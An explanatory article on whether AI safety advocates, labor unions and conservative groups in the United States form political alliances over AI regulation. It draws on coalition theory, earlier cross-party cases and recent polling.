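# Alliances between AI safety advocates, working-class voters and conservatives in the United States

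## The groups involved and the laws they argue about

In the United States, the people who campaign for legal limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the people who are wary of it in daily life have mostly belonged to different social groups. The campaigners came largely from universities, technology firms and the philanthropies around them. Many of the people who are wary of AI are workers who fear for their jobs, parents, churchgoers and people who live near new computing sites, and many of them vote Republican. Since 2025, some leaders from these groups have taken the same side in a few fights in Congress and the states. Whether that amounts to an alliance depends on what each group wants from the law and on how strictly "alliance" is defined.

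### From the open letters to the midterms

AI risk reached a wide American public in 2023. In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published that March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the frontier model of that spring. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers new systems every year. Legislators need a fixed threshold, and they tend to base it on computing power. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 state bill discussed in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), covered developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

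Two months after the pause letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading academic researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. No leader from Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Superintelligence here means AI that would far outperform all humans at nearly all mental tasks, such as a single system that designs drugs better than any chemist and argues cases better than any lawyer. Since autumn 2026, the Trump administration and some Republicans have used "Super Intelligence"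 much more loosely, as a name for AI in general.

In 2025 Congress fought over preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. The clearest example was a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. That December President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from certain federal broadband funds. An executive order is not a statute, and Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued throughout that a president has no power to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

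Technology companies want one national rulebook because fifty sets of rules cost money to follow. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that most of that sum is extra tax revenue the group's own economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and that no independent estimate backs it. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who wrote the Utah bill, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that states acted because Congress had not, and that a three-year freeze on their laws would be "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

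Floor preemption is a possible compromise that overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. If Congress gave developers fifteen days to report a dangerous incident, a state could still require them to report it within three. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a floor for the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers that she introduced with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

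In March 2026 people from left and right signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and in November voters gave Democrats both houses of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). AI entered that campaign through data centers and political spending. Data centers, where AI runs, are buildings full of computers with the power supply and cooling equipment they need. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) shows one in Garland, Texas, where crews in March 2026 were building out rooftop chillers and the water lines that feed them. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the best-known one on the industry's side, took $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's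 president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026).

### What each group wants and fears

The groups understand the word "safety" differently. According to an earlier edition of the same guide, Gage's *The AI Factions*, AI safety advocates use it to mean protection from extinction, AI ethics groups to mean freedom from bias, and Trump's populist supporters to mean the protection of children, while the tech right sees it as a pretext for rules that shield big firms from competition.

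AI safety advocates are people and organizations whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Most want binding duties on frontier developers, and some want a halt. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the group to a 1990s mailing list of technology enthusiasts. One of them, the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible but later came to want it stopped. The group also grew out of effective altruism, a movement that began in Oxford philosophy circles and tries to do the most good by using evidence and reason. Unions and churches played little part in this history. Effective altruism's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has directed more than $530 million to AI risk work since 2016. Justen discloses that it also funds the journalism center where he works.

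Tom Perriello, a Democratic candidate for Congress in rural Virginia, complained in The New Republic in September 2026 that the safety camp focuses on the risk it understands best and often neglects risks that voters know from experience: lost jobs, scams against aging parents, and children hooked on screens. His evidence comes from conversations on the campaign trail, and some of it supports the safety camp's focus. A 73-year-old watermelon grower told him that "rogue bots" might kill everyone. According to Justen, the advocates' concerns have also widened since 2023 to include job loss and the concentration of power.

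AI safety advocates disagree about Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded out of concern for safety. Yudkowsky's circle considers it hypocritical for building what it warns against, while others see it as a cautious company that can set a standard for the rest. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network of super PACs supports candidates of both parties who favor rules for AI. Workers and conservatives who distrust AI companies will therefore find that one of these companies is funding the campaign to regulate AI.

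AI ethics groups focus on the harm AI does now. They object to facial recognition and hiring software that reproduce old prejudices, to mass surveillance, to the treatment of workers and to the environmental cost of data centers. Their best-known figure is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. Some of these groups argue that talk of a future superintelligence draws attention away from present abuses, as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) explains. That charge has caused resentment between two camps that both want regulation. Justen adds that the ethics camp, which has merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI, tends to despise AI products more than the people who think AI may end the world do. Gage counts a newer set of progressives separately, as "AI populists",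 because their quarrel is with whoever controls the technology.

Labor unions mostly want a say in how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, has nearly 15 million members, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it asks for workers' input from research through to the bargaining table, and for enforcement that employers take seriously. Liz Shuler, its president, calls the movement "anti-greed" and denies that it is against technology. Hsu (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, also cites the federation's survey of 1,200 workers, 95 percent of whom wanted people, not AI, to decide on hiring, firing and pay. In California, unions pressed the governor in September 2026 to sign nine bills on AI at work, and their state federation's president described one aim as "no AI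 boss", according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*. Union leaders also dislike federal preemption of state AI rules. They criticized Trump's legislative framework of March 2026, which called on Congress to overturn those rules, as bad for workers, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports.

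Unions disagree about data centers. Construction brings years of work to electricians, plumbers and pipe fitters, and the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers asked its 900,000 members to lobby their elected officials against any moratorium on building. Just before the midterms, Bomey (2026) found in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that unions like the construction jobs but fear for the jobs that AI might replace. Two educators' unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, fund the Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that tries to make AI-industry money a political liability for candidates. In Gage's reading, the AFL-CIO has not brought these unions to a single position.

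Populists on the right distrust large companies and technology elites as well as government. Their best-known figure is Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and their most active legislator is Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. They fear that AI will do to office and factory workers what globalization did to manufacturing towns, and that a few very rich men will rule everyone else, which Bannon calls "technofeudalism". Bannon wants slower development, a national regulator and an end to Chinese access to American AI technology.

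It is harder to say how many voters support these groups. Tim Estes, whose company makes AI tools for children's online safety, told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, that the parts of Trump's coalition at odds with the tech right make up 80 percent or more of its base, but he cited no survey. According to a source in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), Humans First, which says it represents that base, has no influence in the White House.

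Religious conservatives often side with the populists, but they base their arguments on the family and human nature. They want to limit children's access to chatbots and give religious communities a say in federal AI policy. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Mitchell that Silicon Valley lacks the wisdom to settle moral and religious questions alone. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation attributed the dispute to different ideas of what a human being is, since someone who thinks people have souls will define a good life differently from someone who thinks they are programmable matter. Some of the language religious conservatives use comes from Catholic teaching. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* notes that conservative skeptics warmly received the papal encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, which warns of the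 dangers of AI.

The tech right consists of investors, executives and officials who want fast AI development and light regulation. Its members include Andreessen, David Sacks, who was until recently Trump's adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to cure diseases and bring rapid growth, and they fear that regulation would let China take the lead. They also accuse safety advocates of fronting for companies that want to use regulation to crush smaller rivals. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* includes this charge in its survey of the camps. According to The American Conservative, the tech right is the smallest camp among conservatives and the most influential. Most elected Republicans fall between the tech right and the skeptics. They favor business and usually side with the tech right, but voters' anger could change their position.

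Groups on the right can be hard to label because sources may classify the same group differently. The American Conservative describes the Alliance for a Better Future as socially conservative and quotes its adviser on the harm AI does to children and workers. Gage counts it among the tech right's allies because of the Republican Senate candidates it paid to support.

### Who counts as working class, and who as conservative

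"Working class" describes a person's place in the economy and "conservative" describes a person's opinions, so the two groups can overlap. A hotel cleaner who votes Democratic, for example, may hold strict views on family life. In *AIPolitics 18*, Saunders plots party politics on two axes, an economic one and a social one. In 1960, economic questions alone nearly separated the two parties' voters, and a socially conservative worker could comfortably vote Democratic. Social questions then came to matter more in dividing the parties' voters. The same worker may now hear a message about corporate greed from one party and a message about the family from the other.

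Researchers measure class by education, income, occupation or union membership, and the choice changes who gets counted. Five invented people make the point.

| Person | No four-year degree | Low income | Manual, service or routine job | Union member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician on data center sites, well paid | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hospital nurse with a bachelor's degree | no | no | no | yes |
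| Home care aide | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Owner of a roofing firm, no degree | yes | no | no | no |
| Part-time college lecturer | no | yes | no | no |

Pollsters often use education to measure class because respondents answer the question readily and their degrees rarely change. This measure counts a roofing contractor without a degree as working class but excludes a nurse with a four-year degree, whose union has fought hospital software for years. Defining class by union membership would include teachers, professors and screenwriters but exclude most American workers, who belong to no union. "Working class" here means people without a four-year degree or in manual, service or routine jobs, and a finding based on one measure can't be assumed to hold for another.

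### Agreement and alliance

Mint's *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that eight in ten Americans tell pollsters they support regulating AI even if it slows innovation. These people gave the same answer to a poll question, but they have no common bill and may never have met. Similarly, at the Washington panel in December 2026, Fiefia, Butler and the president of the technology trade group all wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed over whether Congress or the states should have final authority.

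To pass a law, an alliance needs a shared demand specific enough to write into it. On September 15, 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington, and attacked the power of technology "oligarchs". But Sanders asked for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon asked for a slower pace and a quarantine against China. Blocking a proposal requires less agreement. In the moratorium fight of 2025, Sanders, Bannon, Hawley and Senator Elizabeth Warren only had to agree that the same clause should be removed.

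Allies also work together over time, sharing staff, drafts, contacts and credit. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Democratic legislator from Vermont, co-chair a national task force on state AI policy, which is closer to an alliance than appearing on stage together.

The hardest requirement of an alliance is a willingness to sacrifice something for a partner. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First Action, told Mint that one question dividing the parties is whether a federal bill should cover only catastrophic risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots. A safety group would be acting as an ally if it risked the whole bill by insisting on the chatbot clause because its religious partners needed it. So would an electricians' union that backed limits on frontier AI knowing that they might lead to fewer data centers.

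## How alliances of unlike groups form and break: theory and earlier cases

Few groups will risk losing a bill they want over a clause that matters to a partner, and scholars explain the exceptions differently. Paul Sabatier thought shared beliefs hold allies together. Bruce Yandle thought a rule lasts when some of its supporters believe in it and others profit from it. Theorists of vote trading have studied bargains between people who want different things. John Zaller's work on public opinion concerns a later danger, when party leaders take opposite sides and their voters follow them.

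### Shared beliefs

Sabatier, a political scientist, built his "advocacy coalition framework" in the 1980s to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more and concern both goals and technical facts. In *Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier and Christopher Weible (2007) sorted people's beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs concern human nature, liberty and equality, and the proper roles of government and markets. People acquire them largely in childhood and rarely give them up. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole field, such as water policy in California, and cover how serious its problems are, what causes them and who should have authority. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the budget of a single program, and change most easily in response to new evidence.

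In this account, people look for allies who share their policy core beliefs, even if their deep core beliefs differ. Sabatier gives the example of a conservative who generally prefers markets but accepts a good deal of government control over water pollution because markets handle it badly. A pastor and a computer scientist could agree that AI companies can't police themselves while disagreeing about whether people have souls. Agreement on a detail is a weaker basis for an alliance. Around Lake Tahoe, people who want to build and people who want to preserve the land might both accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe, and remain opponents on everything else.

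Edella Schlager objected that people with similar beliefs may never work together. Weible tested this in a Californian dispute over marine reserves by asking participants which organizations they tried to coordinate with. Participants tended to name organizations that shared their policy core beliefs, and shared beliefs predicted coordination better than perceived power did. But a coalition can still divide. In this dispute, recreational and commercial fishers both opposed the reserves but disagreed about what was causing the problem and coordinated separately.

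Sabatier also described a "devil shift", in which people remember defeats more than victories and so come to see their opponents as more powerful and more wicked than they are. Fear of a common opponent draws allies closer, so hostility to AI companies could bring unions and religious conservatives together. But the devil shift makes an alliance harder if each has spent thirty years regarding the other as the opponent.

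The framework does less to explain why groups join a coalition when they would benefit just as much from the resulting law without joining. Sabatier suggested that trust makes cooperation easier and that the devil shift makes it seem urgent, but he acknowledged that nobody had tested these ideas. He also cited research on offshore oil leasing which found that self-interest mattered more to groups organized around economic gain than to those organized around a cause. Unions are partly economic groups, so shared beliefs alone may not keep them in a coalition.

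### Different motives, one rule

In Yandle's theory, groups can support the same law without sharing beliefs or even meeting. Yandle, an economist, reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and was surprised to find that companies sometimes feared losing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

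Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* argued more sharply that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it. The Baptists supply a public reason and the bootleggers supply money. Their interests diverge in the details. Bootleggers would never back a ban on Sunday drinking, since they want less competition and plenty of drinkers. Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups and the eastern producers of dirty, high-sulfur coal. The miners of cleaner western coal lost their advantage, and consumers paid for the equipment.

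Yandle remarked that once people know the theory, they find bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. This is also a weakness of the theory, because somebody profits from almost every law, and that doesn't prove they got it passed.

The tech right's charge that safety advocates front for large AI companies is of this kind, and Anthropic's funding of Public First Action makes it easy to believe. Yandle's work suggests checking the details of a law. He treated rules that are stricter for newcomers than for established firms as a sign that bootleggers were involved. Utah's bill would have spared small newcomers because it applied only to the largest training runs. Such a law could still give a large developer that already meets its requirements an advantage over a large rival that does not.

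Yandle wrote that labor, like industry, wants regulators to protect it from competition and technological change. A union that asks for limits on automated firing wants this protection and can say so openly. Its motive differs from that of someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction, but both could support the same clause.

### Trading votes

If no single clause suits both partners, they can trade votes, a practice also called logrolling. Each side votes for a measure it doesn't want in return for support on one it does. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended the practice in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. An ordinary vote gives someone passionately opposed to a measure the same weight as someone who mildly favors it. Trading lets people concede on measures they care little about to win on ones they care about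 a lot. Trading changes the outcome only when a minority cares more than the majority does.

Buchanan and Tullock imagined a township of one hundred farmers who vote on repairs to local roads. Four or five farmers depend on each road but all hundred pay for it, so every repair fails if the farmers vote on it separately and selfishly. Farmers who trade votes get their roads repaired, partly at the expense of those outside the bargain. But a coalition of 51 is unstable, because the 49 farmers left out need only two deserters to form a majority, and they can offer those two excellent roads.

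In this example with invented numbers, a legislature has 100 votes in three blocs. Provision A requires safety tests for frontier AI, and provision B limits the use of software to fire workers. The numbers are each bloc's gain or loss compared with having no law.

| Proposal | Bloc 1 (40 votes) | Bloc 2 (20 votes) | Bloc 3 (40 votes) | Vote against no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | +3 | −1 | −2 | fails, 40 to 60 |
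| B alone | −1 | +3 | −1 | fails, 20 to 80 |
| A and B together | +2 | +2 | −3 | passes, 60 to 40 |

Bloc 3 can't stop the package with its own 40 votes, so it offers to vote for B if bloc 2 drops A. Bloc 2 now gets 3 instead of 2, and bloc 3 loses 1 instead of 3. Together they have 60 votes, so B replaces the package. Bloc 1 ends up at −1, worse off than if it had never made a deal. But blocs 1 and 3, with 80 votes between them, would both prefer no law to B alone, so they could vote B down. The package would then beat having no law, which returns the legislature to where it began.

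Miller, in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (1977), set out the general result. It assumes that all bills are yes-or-no choices and that what each voter wants on one bill doesn't depend on what happens to the others. If a majority then prefers some package to the results of voting on each bill separately, majority preferences must run in a circle, so whatever the legislature chooses, some majority would rather have something else. Tullock had claimed the opposite, that logrolling makes such circles disappear.

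Packages do survive in practice, and the illustration suggests how. Bloc 2 gains only 1 by deserting, so it will stay if it would lose more than that through missed future deals or its own members' anger. A rule allowing only a single vote on the whole bill, with no amendments, would protect the package too. The partners could also come to want each other's provisions. If bloc 2 valued A even slightly above zero, the package would be worth more than 3 to it and bloc 3's offer would fail. Bloc 3 could still tempt bloc 1 with A alone, so bloc 1 would have to value B as well. The partners would then hardly need to trade, and their alliance would be closer to the kind Sabatier describes than to a bargain.

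Nobody knows how often legislators trade votes. They have good reason to hide their deals, and *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) notes that earlier evidence covered only a few votes or legislators. Parties make similar bargains in public. Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that a party combines many policies in one program, and that a voter may support the party because of one issue while disliking its position on all the others.

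### How party leaders divide the public

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist Zaller explained how voters come to hold the rest of a party's positions. He described three steps: receive, accept and sample. People who follow politics closely receive more messages from politicians and commentators. They accept those from people they trust and resist those they recognize as coming from the other side. When a pollster calls, they answer from whatever comes to mind first. His formula for the chance of a liberal answer, as given in adambrown.info's *Zaller The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, is L/(L + C), where L and C are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations in a person's mind. Someone with six liberal considerations and two conservative ones gives the liberal answer three times in four.

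How opinion shifts depends on whether leaders agree. In the late summer of 1971 President Richard Nixon, a Republican, reversed his administration's policy and announced controls on wages and prices, and commentators of all persuasions praised him. A survey of political activists was under way at the time. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, reports that support among Republican activists rose from 37 to 82 percent almost overnight. Democratic activists, who already tended to favor controls, hardly moved, and support among the public as a whole rose about 10 points over the following weeks.

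When leaders disagree, the same process divides voters. Attentive Democrats accept the Democratic message and resist the Republican one, attentive Republicans do the reverse, and people who ignore politics change least. The gap between Democratic and Republican voters is therefore widest among the best informed. Better public information won't necessarily close it, because informed people are the quickest to learn their party's position.

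In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) concluded that he had earlier claimed too much. He still thought leaders could move their followers' stated opinions, and found the evidence for this stronger than ever. But Gabriel Lenz's research had shown that people give these borrowed opinions little weight when they choose a candidate. In Zaller's words, partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it". Some opinions, such as hatred of taxes, also resist leadership, and politicians often follow the opinions they expect voters to form.

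He also changed his mind about where party positions come from. In 1992 he thought experts played a large part in shaping them. By 2012 he gave the main part to interest groups and activists who build parties to get their policies adopted, though he admitted that he lacked strong evidence for the whole account. If he is right, an issue is most likely to turn partisan when an organized group gets one party to adopt it as its own. Both parties still contain groups on either side of the AI question, and researchers have begun running experiments on how much cues from political figures move opinion on it.

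### Unions and environmentalists

In November 1999, union members and environmentalists marched together in Seattle against the World Trade Organization. Journalists called them "Teamsters and Turtles", after the truck drivers' union and the protesters' sea turtle costumes. *Blue-Green Coalitions*, an article in the Journal of World-Systems Research, asked whether the two groups had formed a lasting alliance for practical reasons or had only come together briefly. The marchers had agreed on what to oppose, but the next dispute was about something many union members wanted.

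President George W. Bush proposed drilling for oil in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska. House Republicans agreed to reserve all the new oil-exploration jobs for union workers, and in return, according to National Journal, the Teamsters promoted a study that predicted 735,000 jobs. The American Petroleum Institute had paid for the work behind that figure, which environmentalists considered wildly exaggerated. As in bloc 3's offer, one partner, the unions, got what it most wanted, and the other, the environmentalists, got nothing. The House passed Bush's energy plan by 240 votes to 189 in the summer of 2001 (Buss 2001, *What happened to Teamsters & Turtles?*), and environmentalists said that it couldn't have passed without the unions.

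Most unions didn't follow the Teamsters. In These Times' *Bridging the Labor Environment Gap* names the leaders of the Steelworkers and the Service Employees among the opponents of drilling. According to Grist, environmental leaders were at the AFL-CIO on the morning of September 11, 2001, waiting to discuss a joint position on energy and the refuge with the federation's president. Staff from several unions and environmental groups also met to discuss global warming, but AlterNet's *Enough Blue-Green Bickering* (2002) reports that the Mineworkers and some building trades resisted even talking about common ground. The Teamsters' president, James P. Hoffa, backed the drilling and still won re-election with 65 percent of the vote. UPI (2002) suggested the result was a verdict on the alliance with environmentalists, although union members choose a president for many reasons.

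The Steelworkers and the Sierra Club founded a permanent organization, the BlueGreen Alliance, in 2006. The Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA), which represents construction workers, joined a few months before its president, Terry O'Sullivan, told a green-jobs conference in February 2009 that corporations had for too long forced workers to choose between jobs and the earth. Congress was then preparing a climate bill, and federal recovery money was paying for construction. Laskow explains in *Labor Pains, Evergreen* that by January 2012 the bill had failed and the money had run out.

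A dispute over the Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried Canadian oil toward refineries in Texas, ended the partnership. The Obama administration denied the pipeline a permit on January 18, 2012, and O'Sullivan complained in LIUNA's *Statement on Keystone XL Pipeline Decision* (2012) that the president had sided with environmentalists against construction workers. Two days later, LIUNA (2012) announced that it had left the BlueGreen Alliance because some of the alliance's members had attacked the project. The alliance itself had taken no position on the pipeline, according to a Politico report quoted by Daily Kos, but many of its members had signed a statement backing Obama. The alliance's neutrality did not keep LIUNA from leaving, because its partners were campaigning against a project that would have employed its members. When President Joe Biden canceled the permit on his first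 day in office in 2021, O'Sullivan objected in LIUNA's *Canceling Keystone Kills Union Jobs* (2021) that workers were losing jobs with nothing to replace them.

These alliances held when the partners shared a project that benefited both. Seven years after the Teamsters joined the coalition for Arctic drilling, Hoffa announced that the union was leaving. NRDC's *The Blue-Green Alliance is Red Hot* describes the announcement, which he made at a conference in Oakland where unions, environmentalists and religious groups were working to reduce diesel pollution at ports. Truck drivers would breathe cleaner air, and nobody had to give up a job because the ports would still need trucks.

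Data centers divide unions today much as the pipeline did, but the comparison is weaker for frontier AI. Unlike a pipeline, AI software might do the work of bookkeepers, so many unions have their own grievances against the AI industry. Safety tests for frontier models also don't cancel construction contracts, although a long halt to training might.

### Conservatives and criminal justice reform

The alliance for criminal justice reform lasted longer and passed a federal law. The alliance began in the states. In 2007 Texas expected to need about 17,000 more prison beds within five years. Jerry Madden, a Republican who chaired the House corrections committee, and John Whitmire, his Democratic counterpart in the Senate, persuaded the legislature to spend $241 million on treatment and alternatives to prison instead.

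Conservatives had their own reasons to support this. Fiscal conservatives disliked the cost of prisons, libertarians disliked the power of the state, and many evangelicals believed offenders could redeem themselves. Charles Colson, a former Nixon aide who had served time, had founded the ministry Prison Fellowship in 1976. In 2010 a Texas research group started Right on Crime, a campaign whose supporters included Newt Gingrich and Ronald Reagan's attorney general, Edwin Meese. Republican legislators could now vote for shorter sentences and point to supporters whom no one would call soft on crime. In Zaller's terms, the message reached conservatives from sources they already trusted.

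A bill to shorten federal sentences cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2015 by 15 votes to 5 but never reached the floor. In May 2018 the House passed a narrower bill, the First Step Act, by 360 votes to 59. It improved prison programs and let prisoners earn earlier transfer out of prison, but it left sentencing almost unchanged. Many civil rights groups opposed it for that reason, and Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, held out for sentencing changes rather than accept the prison measures alone. The Senate added some reductions in mandatory sentences, Trump endorsed the bill in November, and it passed the Senate by 87 votes to 12 and the House by 358 to 36. Trump signed it on December 21, 2018.

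The partners could disagree about why prisons were a problem, but they needed a bill with something in it for each of them, negotiators who would refuse to split it up, and a president whose support made it safe for Republicans to back. The result was modest, since federal prisons hold only about one in eight American prisoners.

AI campaigners are in a much weaker position than criminal justice reformers were. The reformers could show Congress a decade of results from Texas and savings for taxpayers, while state AI laws are new and cost money to enforce. Federal prosecutors lobbied against the First Step Act, but no industry as wealthy as the AI companies did. Conservatives could also support the bill without creating new powers over private business, because it reduced a power the state already had.

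### Climate change

Climate change is the precedent AI safety advocates most fear repeating. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said global warming had begun to have effects. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

During those years some evangelicals tried to bring conservatives into the climate campaign by giving them their own reason to act. They spoke of "creation care", the duty to look after a world that God made. In February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders, including the pastor Rick Warren, launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative and called for federal limits on carbon dioxide. But 22 others, including Colson, who had done much to make prison reform respectable among conservatives, had already written to the National Association of Evangelicals to say that global warming was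 not a consensus issue. The association took no position. The climate campaign then lost its main contact there over an unrelated issue when Richard Cizik, the association's vice president and the best-known champion of creation care, resigned in December 2008 after expressing support for same-sex civil unions in a radio interview.

Having business allies wasn't enough for climate advocates either. Yandle described how corn growers used global warming to defend the subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, and how Enron's renewable energy division backed President Bill Clinton's climate plan, which included $3.6 billion in tax credits. In Yandle's terms, these businesses were willing "bootleggers", who support a policy for profit, alongside sincere "Baptists", who support it on principle. But coal and oil producers had more to lose than the corn growers had to gain, and Clinton never sent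 the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, to the Senate for approval.

By 2008, opinion on the climate had become part of a larger set of party positions. In a survey from that year, Zaller found that among the best-informed quarter of registered voters, 63 percent of those who wanted American troops out of Iraq favored government action on warming, compared with 11 percent of those who wanted the troops to stay. He counted people with no opinion as opponents of action, which lowers both figures somewhat. The war in Iraq has no bearing on the effects of carbon dioxide, so many people had probably learned both positions from the same leaders. Zaller conceded that a single survey can't prove this, since informed people may reach both views from their own values.

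Republican support for climate legislation in Congress also fell. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions, with eight Republicans in favor, but the bill died in the Senate. The next year Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a tax on carbon, lost his primary runoff by more than two to one. In 2022 Congress passed a climate law as part of the Inflation Reduction Act, with no Republican votes.

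Creation care gave evangelicals a good argument for climate action, but it didn't protect Republican politicians enough from their own party. Prison reformers had won over conservative organizations before they needed many votes in Congress. The leading conservative organizations mostly opposed the climate campaigners, whose most famous spokesman was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president.

AI differs from climate change in ways that could help a cross-party alliance. Limits on carbon threatened the main employers in coal and oil regions, many of them Republican, while the largest AI companies are based in heavily Democratic parts of California and Washington State. Voters can also see a chatbot's effect on a child for themselves, without having to trust a model as they did with climate change. The AI camps have no equivalent of Al Gore so far, and Hawley and Bannon want restrictions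 that Trump's advisers have resisted. But Trump has already shown loyal Republicans which side he is on by issuing an order against state AI laws, and he can send that signal again at any time.

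## What surveys show about Republicans and Democrats

Republican voters support Trump more than they support his AI policy. In a poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September 2026, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his work as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and another 42 percent were unsure. The results sheet, *Trump and AI* (2026), names no sponsor, so the figures deserve some caution. But in a larger Reuters/Ipsos poll in October, a third of Republicans said the administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

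How far Republicans and Democrats differ on AI depends on what a pollster asks. People who worry about AI don't necessarily want a law against it or trust either party to write one, and they may vote entirely on other issues, such as grocery prices. Headlines about "what Americans think of AI" often confuse worry, support for laws, trust in the parties and voting priorities.

### Worry about AI

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series of surveys, which ask whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in June 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* reported that Republicans and Democrats expressed the same level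 of concern for the first time in results Pew published in November 2025. They still differed widely on whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI.

The parties seem to have moved apart again since then. In a poll that ended on June 1, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. When YouGov asked a similar question in July, the figures were 68 and 56 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in October AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, put the figures at about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. The gap grew from 5 points to 12 and then to about 25, although some of the last increase may come from the change of pollster. Most of the movement was among Republicans.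 Zaller's theory would predict a fall in Republican worry if Republicans were following Trump, but their worry had already fallen by July, two months before he began attacking AI "doomers" online.

Company reputations have shifted in the same way. In 2024, OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris ranking was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026 the gap was 12 points, and Axios (2026) reported that the gaps for Nvidia and Meta had also widened.

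The gap between the parties also depends on which danger a poll names. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and of AI eliminating many jobs. Most Democrats (68 percent) and Republicans (55 percent) also saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI. The parties disagreed most about economic inequality, which 66 percent of Democrats but only 36 percent of Republicans called a high risk. Forty percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

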